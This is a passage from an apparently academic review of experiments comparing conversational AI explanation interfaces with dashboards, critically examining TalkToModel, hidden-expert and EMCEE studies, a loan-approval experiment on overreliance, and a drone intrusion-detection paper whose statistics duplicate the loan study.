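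In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi randomly chose which customers of a leading French robo-adviser saw graphical explanations of their recommended risk level. The explanations did not reliably make customers follow the recommendation. With or without an explanation, phone users accepted it more often than computer users, and first-time users more often than returning users, though the researchers did not assign devices or experience at random. These customers had real money at stake, unlike the Robex participants. But a firm can hardly give its customers unsuitable recommendations on purpose, so such a trial can measure how often people accept advice, not whether they would reject bad advice.

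## Asking a model questions in plain language

Robex's customers could read messages but apparently couldn't send any, whereas TalkToModel lets people type questions about a machine-learning model and get answers about its predictions. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that people answered questions about a model faster and more accurately with TalkToModel than with a dashboard. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) found that people understood and trusted explanations more after discussing them with a hidden human expert. These are the most favourable results for dialogue, but neither experiment tested whether people would doubt a model when it was wrong.

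### From a question to a query

TalkToModel works with data in tables, such as loan applications or patient records, and with any model that sorts the rows into classes. It handles a question in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a query, a short command in a formal language that the researchers designed.
2. The program runs the query on the data, the model or an explanation method.
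3. The program inserts the results into a prewritten sentence and displays it.

For example, a user might ask, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" The language model turns this into the query "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". The first half selects the people, and the second half ranks the features by importance and returns the top three.

Users can also ask what-if questions. In one published conversation, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30 and what would happen if their body mass index were 10 points higher. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them, and for 69.9% after the change. The user can then ask about "these people", because the query language has commands that look up the previous selection. Slack and colleagues found that the language could express 30 of 31 standard questions that earlier researchers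 had compiled after interviewing designers of AI products.

The language model only translates the user's question. The program calculates the figures in its answer and takes the wording from templates, so it can't invent a result the way chatbots that compose their own answers sometimes do.

Methods for scoring feature importance often disagree, so TalkToModel tries several and picks the one that best matches the model. It adds random noise to the features that a method ranks highest and records how far the prediction moves:

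fudge score = average of |original prediction − prediction after noise on the chosen features|

Suppose a method ranks Ana's debts first and her credit history second. The program calculates one score with noise on her debts alone and another with noise on both features, then adds the two scores. It stops at two because Ana has five features and it uses half the number, rounded down. A method that ranked her steady job first would get a lower total if her job barely affected the prediction. The explanation with the highest total describes the model most faithfully, but the model may still be wrong about Ana.

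### Mistranslated questions

To train the language model, the researchers wrote 687 templates that paired a question with its query and left blanks for details such as feature names and numbers. Filling in the blanks produced 20,000 to 40,000 training examples for a typical dataset. To test the model, they wrote 50 new questions for each of three datasets, on diabetes, credit and reoffending, and asked Mechanical Turk workers to reword them. The model's translation of a question counted as correct only if it matched the intended query exactly.

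The best version of the program translated 76.8% of the diabetes questions correctly, 66.4% of the reoffending questions and 63.5% of the credit questions. It did much worse on questions that combined commands in ways missing from the training examples, translating 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6% correctly, respectively. Slack and colleagues say the overall results show a high degree of accuracy, which seems generous when the program mistranslated between 23% and 37% of the questions, depending on the topic.

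Some of these mistakes would be harmless, since two different queries can return the same answer. Others could be hard to notice, because the program forces the language model to produce a valid query, so a mistranslated question usually leads to a clear answer to a different question instead of an error message. If the loan officer asks about applicants with debts above 9,000 euros and the query selects those below, he gets accurate figures about the wrong people. TalkToModel restates the selection in its answers, for example "data with age greater than 30.0", so a careful reader can catch this kind of mistake, but someone in a hurry may look only at the number.

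In the user study, TalkToModel failed to resolve 6 of over 1,000 messages, far fewer than expected from the test. The study's tasks were mostly simple, and the count may leave out messages that the system turned into valid queries for the wrong question. Participants also averaged more than three messages per task, so some may have rephrased a question until the answer made sense. Newer language models probably translate questions into queries better. *Explainability Assistant*, a thesis about a similar system, reports notably improved accuracy at this step.

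### Finding answers with TalkToModel and a dashboard

In a user study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2023, Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, including doctors, pharmacists and dentists, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with each interface, in random order and after a tutorial, and could choose "Could not determine" as an answer.

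| | Health workers: dashboard | Health workers: TalkToModel | Professionals: dashboard | Professionals: TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row multiplies the two above it. TalkToModel also halved the median time per question, from 158.8 seconds to 76.3.

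Most health workers preferred TalkToModel: 82.2% found it easier, 84.4% felt they worked faster with it, 77.7% felt more confident in their answers and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it. The professionals were just as positive about ease and speed, but only seven of the 13 said they would be more likely to use it. One said they would rather look at the data themselves than get an answer within seconds.

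Both interfaces could answer every question, so this comparison comes closer to equal information than the admissions study did. The dashboard was interactive too, with tabs and what-if queries, so the experiment doesn't show whether dialogue beats a static explanation. Participants' mistakes with the dashboard show how hard it can be to navigate. Nearly half came from two questions about the most important features for a single patient. To answer them, participants had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features.

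The test also suited TalkToModel unusually well. One question asked whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about patient 49, and another asked how likely diabetes would be for patient 293 if the patient's BMI were five points lower. Participants could type almost the same words into TalkToModel and copy the answer. Their scores therefore measure how well they could look up facts about the model. That ability is useful, but it isn't objective understanding in the sense of predicting what the model will do, as the lenders in Chromik and colleagues' experiment had to.

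### Trust in the interface

The study didn't test whether participants trusted wrong predictions or whether TalkToModel helped them reject those predictions. One question in each set asked how many patients the model had misclassified in a particular way, so participants could see that it made mistakes. But they never had to diagnose a patient or decide whether to accept a prediction.

TalkToModel has a command that might help. It fits a small decision tree to the model's past errors and describes the groups of people for whom the model is often wrong. In the published conversation, it finds a group of 53 patients over 30 for whom the model's predictions were wrong 62.3% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people need this kind of pattern to trust a model's correctness. A doctor who knew about the group could be more sceptical of the model's prediction for a patient in it. But the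 same answer lists groups of eight patients and two patients, and patterns in groups that small could easily be due to chance. None of the study's ten questions asked participants to find or use such a pattern.

After each question, participants rated how much they agreed that they trusted the interface "to understand machine learning models". Health workers' ratings of TalkToModel rose from roughly "somewhat agree" at the first question to "agree" at the fifth. Much of this trust may have been warranted, because TalkToModel was helping them answer correctly and quickly. But the ratings measured trust in the interface, not in the diabetes model. TalkToModel would describe a bad model just as smoothly, and a doctor who has learned to rely on its descriptions may start to rely on the model's predictions too.

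The professionals reported about the same trust and confidence with both interfaces during the study, even though over a third of their dashboard answers were wrong and none of their TalkToModel answers were. Their confidence wasn't a good guide to their accuracy, although 13 people are too few for firm conclusions. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier for non-experts to understand "could lead to a false sense of trust".

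### A hidden expert

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much a good conversation could help before anyone built a chatbot to provide one. They recruited 120 university students and staff who had not been involved in research on explainable AI. Half spent about 15 minutes chatting online with what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert in machine learning was typing the answers. The other half spent 15 minutes reading the same static explanation alone.

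Each participant saw one of two kinds of explanation for neural networks that classify photographs. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the parts of a picture that mattered most to the prediction. LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction and marks the regions that supported it.

For the objective test, participants looked at five pictures that three networks had classified the same way. They saw each network's explanation and had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new pictures. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The networks' real accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. In one example, all three recognised a Siamese cat, but the most accurate network's explanation highlighted the cat's head and body, while another's also highlighted the background.

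Participants took the test and rated their understanding and trust, both on scales from 1 to 7, before and after the conversation or reading.

| Explanation and group | Right network chosen | Self-reported understanding | Trust in the explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
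| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

Conversation raised test scores by 12 percentage points more than reading did, or about 0.6 of a question out of five, with either kind of explanation. It also raised self-reported understanding by about 1.1 points more and trust by about 0.7 points more. By a rough calculation, these differences are 0.6, 0.85 and 0.7 standard deviations. Self-reported understanding and trust therefore rose slightly more than scores, whereas in the admissions study by Cheng and colleagues, interaction raised scores much more than self-reported understanding. However, a five-question test is a crude measure, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.85 may mean little.

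Conversation also increased acceptance. The researchers measured this by asking people how useful and easy to use the explanations were and whether they wanted to use them again. In the conversation groups, usefulness ratings rose from 5.09 to 5.92 for LIME and from 5.49 to 6.12 for Grad-CAM, but they fell slightly in both reading groups. Zhang and colleagues published the final version of the paper in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* in May 2025.

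Judging by the chat logs, conversation helped because an expert could correct mistakes as soon as they showed up in a question, while someone reading alone might never find out about them. Several participants took the heatmap literally and thought the network recognised animals by their temperature. They asked how it measured the heat and why lifeless objects were warmer than their surroundings. Others mistook the explanation method for the program classifying the pictures.

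Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pictures were relatively easy to understand, since only 16 of the 397 questions were about how to read them. But the confusion about heat suggests otherwise, and people who don't realise they have misread a picture have no reason to ask how to read it.

The reading group was a weak comparison because the conversation group could learn many facts that the reading group wasn't given. A better static explanation could have included answers to the most common questions and a note that the heatmap has nothing to do with temperature. If people learned as much from that explanation, designers could get most of the benefit without a chatbot.

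### Two chatbots instead of the expert

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert from their earlier experiment with software. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group talked to LLaVA-1.5, a general model that can discuss pictures. Another talked to EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that they had trained further on conversations about explanations. The third group read alone for 15 minutes.

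EMCEE generated its own training conversations, 2,000 in each of five rounds. A separate program removed answers it classified as false before EMCEE trained on the rest. The program classified 79.5% of test sentences correctly, so some false answers probably remained. Three people rated samples of answers from EMCEE and LLaVA-1.5 and still found EMCEE's more accurate.

The test was the same as before, but with four explanation methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM. Averaged over the four, the results were:

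| Group | Right network chosen | Self-reported understanding | Trust in the explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 | 4.05 → 4.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 | 4.14 → 4.44 |
| EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

The benefit doesn't depend on having a human expert. People who used EMCEE improved by 21 percentage points, more than those who had the expert's help. However, the two experiments used different sets of explanation methods, and the later one had only five people for each combination of group and method.

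LLaVA-1.5 produced about 60% of EMCEE's gain in self-reported understanding but less than 40% of its gain in test scores. The samples are too small for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if people feel better informed after a conversation even when the answers are less reliable. Without a test, someone talking to a mediocre chatbot would have little way of knowing how much they had learned.

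The evidence on trust contains a statistical error. *Conversational Explanations* reports F(1, 116) = 43.7 for the difference between groups in how trust changed, the same figure as in the earlier paper. The 116 degrees of freedom fit an experiment with 120 participants, but this one had 60, so the figure was probably copied by mistake. The averages still favour EMCEE, but the published test of that difference is unreliable.

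### Was the extra trust warranted?

The experiment with the hidden expert offers some evidence that conversations can produce warranted trust. People became better at choosing the best of the three networks after a conversation, and trust can follow a model's quality only if people can tell good models from bad ones.

But the researchers measured trust in the explanation method, not in the networks. They asked participants how competent and dependable the method was, and whether they had faith in it. Someone could trust Grad-CAM because it clearly shows that a network relies on the wrong part of a picture, and so trust the network less.

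Trust in the explanation methods also did not closely follow how much they helped. After talking to the expert, people chose the right network 92% of the time with Grad-CAM but only 53% of the time with LIME, yet their trust rose by almost the same amount, 0.79 points for Grad-CAM and 0.77 for LIME. No participant saw both methods, so they could not compare them, and helping people choose a network is only one use of an explanation. Still, the nearly equal gains suggest that much of the extra trust came from the conversation itself.

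The researchers also chose pictures for which the better network had the more sensible explanation, and the explanations that people discussed with the expert were reasonable too, because the study was testing whether people could understand an informative explanation. A participant could therefore do well on the test with a simple rule, such as choosing the network whose explanation highlights most of the animal and least of the background. But a sensible-looking explanation can come from a poor network or misrepresent how a good one works, and following the rule would then produce unwarranted trust. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether participants' trust was misplaced.

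Participants thought they were talking to a machine, so their higher trust can't have come from knowing that an expert was helping them. But the answers did come from an expert, who could recognise a confused question. One participant asked how anyone could be sure that the explanation method followed the same logic as the network. An honest expert would admit that it sometimes doesn't. A chatbot that confidently reassured the participant instead might raise trust just as much, with less justification.

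To find out how much of the extra trust was warranted, the researchers could have had some participants discuss misleading explanations with the expert and checked whether their trust fell.

### Dialogue in healthcare

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) returns to the comparison between a conversational assistant and a dashboard. It argues that a dashboard works only if users can match a clinical question to the right view, and that people without machine-learning training may look at the screen passively instead of investigating. This fits the mistakes health workers made with the dashboard in the TalkToModel study.

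The paper also cites two studies that bear on trust. In a study of 30 healthcare professionals, conversation helped participants understand a model's assessments, and linking the answers to evidence helped them trust the model appropriately. In the other, 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions with a model's help, and their stated trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on it. Overreliance and rejection of good advice both appeared among those with the most extreme levels of trust.

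He et al. observed people's decisions directly and found that participants relied too much on the AI whether they used a chatbot or a dashboard.

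## A loan-approval experiment with dashboards and chatbots

TalkToModel's users only had to find facts about a model. Gaole He and colleagues had 306 people make loan decisions with a model's advice, which most of them could explore through a dashboard or a chatbot. Each person decided once before seeing the advice and once after. This let the researchers calculate RAIR, how often people switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and RSR, how often they kept their own answer when only they were right. RSR was lower with every kind of explanation than without one, and lowest with a chatbot that ran on a language model.

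### Ten applicants, judged twice

Participants decided whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. They saw eleven features of each applicant, including income, loan amount and credit history, both in a table and in sentences. They made a first decision, ranked the three features that had influenced it most, and rated their confidence. They then saw the model's prediction and answered the same questions again.

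The model was an XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The researchers picked ten applicants, of whom the model judged seven correctly and three incorrectly. It rejected two good applicants and approved one bad one, and was highly confident in two of these three mistakes. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice were right about 60% of the time. Someone who followed the model every time would therefore beat the average person working alone.

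The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and more than three quarters had no background in machine learning. Each received £4, plus 5 pence for every correct final decision. They had no information about an applicant beyond what the model was given, so they could only compare the model's explanations with their general ideas about who repays loans.

### Five ways to explain a prediction

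Four of the five groups could use the same five explanation methods:

| Method | Question it answers | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | How does a feature affect creditworthiness in general? | A chart of the predicted probability as one chosen feature varies |
| SHAP | Which features mattered most for this prediction? | A bar chart of the features for and against it |
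| MACE, a search for counterfactuals | What is the smallest change that would switch the prediction? | A description of the change |
| What-if query | What would the model predict for a different profile? | A new prediction after the user edited the profile |
| Decision tree | Which steps led to this prediction? | A path through a series of tests |

The last method needs some caution, because one path through one tree can only approximate a model that combines many trees.

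The 61 people in the control group saw the model's prediction without any explanation. Another 61 had a dashboard with a tab for each method.

A third group of 62 used a scripted chatbot. They chose a topic with a button, then a question, but couldn't type their own. The chatbot answered and offered the choices again. In *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, a master's thesis on the first four groups, Aishwarya (2023) adds that the chatbot showed the same charts as the dashboard, with extra sentences and a typing indicator before each reply.

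The fourth group (61 people) had a version of this chatbot that brought up the user's own reasons. The fifth (also 61) could type anything to a chatbot built on GPT-4, a language model that newer ones now outperform. GPT-4 chose a method to answer each question, ran it and wrote up the result. This group sent 1,946 messages, about 32 per person, and roughly 40% were questions the chatbot had suggested.

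In all four groups with explanations, participants had to look at two different explanations for each applicant before they could continue. The instructions didn't mention this rule, so people discovered it only if they tried to move on too early.

### More agreement without a clear gain in accuracy

The p-values in the table come from a test of whether the five groups differ at all.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Chatbot with user's reasons | Language-model chatbot | p |
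|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | .059 |
| Final decisions that agree with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 | < .001 |
| Switched to the AI after first disagreeing | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | .001 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 | .026 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 | < .001 |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 | significant |

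No group was as accurate as the model, which was right 70% of the time. The group using the scripted chatbot came closest, scoring five percentage points higher than the control group, or half a decision more out of ten. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests a true gain of between one and nine points. That range would be wider if it accounted for this being the best of four results, so a modest benefit is possible but the experiment doesn't establish one.

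The evidence that explanations lowered RSR is much stronger than the evidence that they raised RAIR. All four groups with explanations had significantly lower RSR than the control group. Only the scripted chatbot raised RAIR significantly, and the overall test for RAIR did not meet the stricter significance threshold of .0125 that He and colleagues set because they were testing four hypotheses.

Agreement and accuracy together also show how often people followed good and bad advice, by the same arithmetic as in the reoffending experiment. The language-model group's final answers differed from the loan model's predictions in 11% of cases and were 7 percentage points less accurate. They were therefore right to disagree in 2% of cases and wrong to disagree in 9%. The loan model was wrong in 30% of cases, so participants accepted 28 of every 30 wrong predictions. Rounding in the published averages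 could shift the figures below by up to about two points.

| Group | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chatbot | 90% | 87% |
| Chatbot with user's reasons | 85% | 85% |
| Language-model chatbot | 87% | 93% |

The explanations made people agree more with the model whether it was right or wrong. In the control group, agreement was six points higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. The gap nearly vanished with the dashboard and the scripted chatbots and reversed with the language model.

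A low RSR could be reasonable in this task. A participant who always accepted the advice would have had an RSR of 0 and an accuracy of 70%, higher than any group's average accuracy. Following a fairly good adviser is sensible for someone who can't tell its good advice from its bad. But people who defer in this way should also have a higher RAIR. The language-model group had both a lower RSR and a lower RAIR than the scripted-chatbot group. It followed the advice just as often but was worse at choosing when to follow it.

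### Three wrong predictions

The model made only three mistakes, so each person's RSR was based on at most three cases. Most people had fewer, because they misjudged some of those applicants themselves. A rough calculation from the agreement figures gives an average of less than two cases per person, so individual scores must have been very coarse. In the control group, the average score was 0.57 and the standard deviation was 0.46, which is close to the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people presumably scored either 0 or 1.

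Everyone also saw the same three mistakes. With 61 people in a group, the experiment estimates fairly well how such people react to those three applicants, but poorly how they react to a model's errors in general. If the language model happened to write an especially convincing paragraph about one of the three, that alone could explain much of its low RSR. The published tests account for differences between people but not between applicants.

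When people initially disagree with the model, the model is either right or wrong, so their accuracy across all these cases should lie between RAIR and RSR. For the chatbot that brought up users' reasons, it was 0.55, higher than both RAIR (0.52) and RSR (0.26). Averaging each person's fractions separately can produce this result, especially if people with no relevant cases count as zero. Their fractions are actually undefined, because the denominator is zero.

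If they did count as zero, the published RAIR and RSR are both too low. In all five groups, RAIR and RSR sum to less than 1, which would normally mean that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, but here the scoring may partly explain the low sums. The fall in RSR is probably still real, because the percentages of agreement show the same pattern and don't depend on the scoring. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) published their data and code in *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*, so other researchers can recalculate both fractions.

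### No static explanation for comparison

The control group had no explanations, and everyone else had interactive ones. The fall in RSR from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard could therefore come from the interaction, from the explanations themselves, or from spending twelve more minutes on the model's reasons. Static explanations have lowered RSR in other experiments, so interaction may not have contributed to the fall. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group that saw a fixed page, perhaps with the SHAP chart and the counterfactual for each applicant.

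The experiment is better suited to comparing the dashboard with the scripted chatbot, which offered the same methods and charts. Accuracy, RAIR and RSR did not differ significantly between the two, although people with the chatbot took 18 minutes longer. The conversational format had no measurable advantage once the information was nearly equal and the chatbot no longer saved people from having to find the right tab. He and colleagues describe the TalkToModel study as showing better team performance with a conversational interface, but its participants made no decisions. The two results are compatible, since a tool can help people look up information about a model without helping them notice its mistakes.

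The language-model group had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard group (0.11 against 0.29), but the paper reports no significant difference between the language-model group and either scripted-chatbot group. The comparison with the dashboard supports the abstract's claim that language-model conversations "amplified" overreliance, but the experiment doesn't establish that free conversation is worse than scripted conversation.

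### How the language-model group differed

He and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and plans before collecting data, but only for the first four groups. They added the language-model group later, so its result is exploratory and its participants were not randomly assigned along with the others. For the original four groups, the researchers recruited 352 people and excluded 107, almost a third, for failing an attention check or leaving data incomplete. If a long conversation drives away less patient people, those who remain may not be comparable with people who finished a shorter version.

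The language-model group also used different explanations. Its members opened the partial dependence plot 3.6 times on average over the experiment, compared with 13.5 and 14.1 times in the two scripted groups, and used SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries significantly more. The researchers suspect that the fixed order of the scripted choices steered people towards the plot. The plot is the only one of these methods that describes how the model behaves in general; the others explain a single prediction. People who mostly read about why the model made a particular prediction may find that prediction easier to accept, whether or not a language model writes the explanation.

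Some participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, such as whether it thought the application was creditworthy. If it simply repeated the model's prediction, they may have mistaken the reply for a second opinion. The paper doesn't say how often this happened or how the chatbot replied.

Tiredness could also have contributed. The researchers set the payment for a 30-minute task, but the language-model group took 62 minutes, which reduced its pay to about £4 an hour. A participant who wanted to finish had little to lose by accepting the advice, since a mistake cost 5 pence. The data don't separate the effect of tiredness from that of fluent answers, because the most fluent interface was also the slowest.

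### A chatbot that questioned the user's reasons

In the fourth group, the chatbot used the three features that the participant had named after the first decision. If the loan officer had named Ana's debts, income and job, the chatbot would offer him a button for exploring how one of these affects creditworthiness in general. If he asked for the SHAP chart, the counterfactual or the decision tree, the chatbot would add a message about the role his three features played in that explanation, then suggest looking at one more closely.

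He and colleagues expected this to make people examine their own reasoning. It resembles cognitive forcing, where the interface makes people think before they accept advice. It also draws on "evaluative AI", a proposal that systems should offer evidence for and against a person's own decision.

It made no significant difference to trust or reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chatbot. RSR was 0.26 instead of 0.23, and RAIR was 0.52 instead of 0.60. The researchers infer from the lower RAIR that the questioning caused some underreliance, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Users of this version also spent slightly less time on the task, 45 minutes instead of 52, so there is no sign that it made them deliberate longer.

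The chatbot compared users' reasons with the model's reasons, not with independent evidence about the applicant, and this may be a weakness. Suppose the officer has correctly judged Ana creditworthy because of her steady job, and the model wrongly disagrees. The chatbot tells him that her job counted for little in the prediction. This is true, but it doesn't show whether the job should have counted for more. He may take it as a correction and drop a good reason, so the feedback could push people towards the model when it is wrong.

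The model's prediction was also already on the screen when the questioning began. Participants had given a first answer, but the prediction could still influence the conversation. The result counts against this particular design, but it is a weaker guide to systems that ask for reasons before giving any advice or that look for evidence the model has missed.

### What the abstract claims about trust

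He and colleagues report no support for their hypothesis about understanding and only partial support for the one about trust. According to the abstract, however, people can understand the AI system better and trust it more with the conversational interface than with the dashboard. Aishwarya had tested the same two hypotheses on the same four groups and reported support for neither.

The thesis gives the averages for these groups, all on scales from 1 to 5. People without explanations didn't answer the questions about understanding.

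| Rating | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Chatbot with user's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: reliable and competent | 2.96 | 3.30 | 3.28 | 3.41 |
| Trust: understandable and predictable | 3.18 | 3.67 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Trust: general | 2.87 | 3.40 | 3.41 | 3.38 |
| Explanations helped me understand the influential features | – | 4.09 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| I understand why the system gave these explanations | – | 4.13 | 3.95 | 4.03 |

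The partial support for higher trust comes from the second row, where the chatbots lead the dashboard by 0.11 and 0.12 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the chatbots have no consistent lead on the other two trust scales. On self-reported understanding, the scripted chatbot did slightly better than the dashboard on one question and slightly worse on the other.

The difference between having explanations and having none is clearer. In the thesis, the groups differed significantly on all three trust scales. The later paper adjusted for each person's general tendency to trust technology, and only the difference on the scale for understandable and predictable systems remained significant. This adjustment may have removed part of the real effect. People appear to have answered the questions about their general tendency after the ten decisions, so using an interface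 could have influenced those answers too. The answers correlated strongly with general trust in the system (r = .774).

Explanations therefore probably raised trust in a model whose quality stayed the same. The extra trust may still have been warranted, since the control group may have trusted the model too little. To test this by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the researchers would have had to vary the model's accuracy and see whether trust changed with it. Participants' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that the extra trust was warranted, because people with explanations became more willing to accept the model's mistakes.

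The language-model group accepted wrong advice most often, but its average trust was lower (not significantly) on all three scales than that of the other groups with explanations. Its low RSR is evidence of overreliance, but doesn't show that its members overestimated the model. A designer who looked only at the questionnaire would have thought this group the least likely to over-rely on the model.

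### Objective understanding or agreement?

To measure what they call objective feature understanding, He and colleagues compared the three features that each participant ranked as most influential with the ranking from SHAP. The most important of the eleven features was worth 11 points and the least important 1. With the usual formula for this kind of measure, the score is:

score = (r₁ + r₂ ÷ log₂3 + r₃ ÷ 2) ÷ the highest possible value of the same sum

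Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the points for the participant's first, second and third choices, and the first choice counts most. Someone who names SHAP's top two features in the right order and then its least important one gets (11 + 6.3 + 0.5) ÷ 21.8, or about 0.82. Choosing at random would average about 0.59.

In Aishwarya's figures, the control group averaged 0.79, and the dashboard and both scripted-chatbot groups averaged 0.88. The language-model group did significantly worse than these three, according to the later paper. This is surprising, since its members consulted SHAP's ranking more often than the scripted groups did, but they made less use of it.

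The measure captures less than its name suggests, however. Participants named the features behind their own decisions, as in the reoffending study, and nobody asked them which features had mattered to the model or what it would predict. A high score therefore shows that a person used the model's criteria, and someone who understands that the model relies on credit history but deliberately judges by income gets a low score. The researchers found that high scorers were more accurate (r = .332) and concluded that this kind of understanding seems to help people rely on the AI appropriately. But high scorers also agreed with the model more (r = .469), and agreeing more with a model that is right 70% of the time improves accuracy by itself. They were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the model was wrong (r = −.297).

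So the language-model group's poor result doesn't necessarily mean that its members understood the model less. They accepted the model's answers about as often as users of the scripted chatbot did, but had fewer reasons in common with it. That looks more like deference than persuasion, although confirming this would require testing what they thought the model was doing.

### Was it an illusion of explanatory depth?

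He and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the model because the explanations gave them an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understood the model better than they did. They cite Chromik and colleagues' experiment with private lenders, which compared self-ratings of understanding before and after a test. He and colleagues asked for only one rating, at the end, so their experiment could not show that people's confidence in their understanding fell after a test.

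Their evidence is a set of correlations. People who said the explanations had helped them understand the influential features agreed with the model more (r = .254) and had a lower RSR (r = −.293). Higher ratings for the explanations' usefulness and for trust also went with a lower RSR. These relationships are weak, since a correlation of −.293 accounts for less than 9% of the variation in RSR. It is also unclear what caused what. Participants rated their understanding after all ten decisions, so someone who had mostly agreed with the model may have concluded that it made sense to her.

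The correlation between RSR and objective feature understanding was −.297, practically the same as for the self-ratings. If false understanding were the cause, real understanding should have protected people. This result doesn't refute that explanation, because the objective measure partly records agreement with the model's criteria. But it suggests a simpler one, that people who come to see an applicant as the model does will also share its mistakes, even if they don't overestimate their own knowledge.

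The language-model group scored lowest on objective feature understanding among the groups with explanations. But its members didn't rate the explanations significantly higher than others did for completeness, coherence, clarity or usefulness, and they trusted the system slightly less. This group should show the illusion most clearly, with high self-ratings and poor test results, but only the test results clearly fit.

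The researchers also cite the confidence that people reported with each decision. The model's advice and the explanations seemed to raise confidence more in the language-model group than in the scripted-chatbot group. In the language-model group, confidence in final decisions rose over the first few applicants and then fell. In the scripted-chatbot group, confidence before and after the advice converged. The researchers interpret the rise and fall as overconfidence that people later corrected, and the convergence as a sign of better understanding. The curves alone don't establish either interpretation, because they don't show whether confidence matched how often people were right. Average confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups.

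The researchers could have tested the explanation properly by asking participants to rate their understanding before and after predicting the model's output for a few new applicants. If the illusion causes overreliance, the people whose ratings fell most should be those who had accepted the most bad advice. A further experiment could dispel the illusion for half the participants before the loan decisions, then check whether their RSR was higher than the other participants'.

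### Matching figures in a drone study

A later experiment, on software that detects cyberattacks on drones, appears to confirm the findings. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) report that 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning checked 20 alerts, of which the software had judged 14 correctly and six wrongly. One group had no explanations, another had a dashboard, and the third had a chatbot running on the language model Llama 3.1. They conclude that the chatbot raised agreement but lowered RSR.

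The results match those of He and colleagues for the three corresponding groups. Each cell in the table lists the values for no explanation, the dashboard and the language-model chatbot, in that order. H is the test statistic for differences between groups.

| Measure | He and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | H in both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74, 0.86, 0.89 | 0.74, 0.86, 0.89 | 33.66 |
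| Switched to the AI | 0.31, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.31, 0.57, 0.57 | 19.14 |
| RAIR | 0.35, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.48 | 11.01 |
| RSR | 0.57, 0.29, 0.11 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.11 | 38.26 |
| Accuracy | 0.62, 0.65, 0.63 | 0.62, 0.74, 0.71 | 9.09 |

The standard deviations are also identical to two decimal places in every row, including accuracy. The only averages that differ are the accuracy of the dashboard group and that of the chatbot group, yet the value of H for accuracy is the same in both papers.

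Some p-values differ too. Nguyen and colleagues report p = .011 for accuracy and .004 for RAIR, while He and colleagues report .059 and .026. The same H gives a different p-value depending on the number of groups. Nguyen and colleagues' values match three groups, and He and colleagues' match five. With three groups, p = e^(−H/2), so an H of 9.09 gives .011.

H also depends on the number of participants. He and colleagues calculated H from 306 people in five groups. From the RSR averages and standard deviations, one would expect an H of very roughly 38 in a sample of that size, and about 10 with 57 people in three groups.

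Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan experiment. They report slightly higher ratings for the chatbot on the usefulness of the explanations (4.10 against 3.90) and on trust (4.23 against 4.20), but give no significance tests for these differences. Separate experiments with different people, tasks and numbers of decisions are unlikely to agree on every average, standard deviation and test statistic for four measures of reliance, so the drone paper can't count as a replication. The evidence that a language-model chatbot lowers RSR in this kind of comparison still comes from 61 people and three wrong predictions about loans.

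## Language-model interfaces in industrial tasks and error-finding

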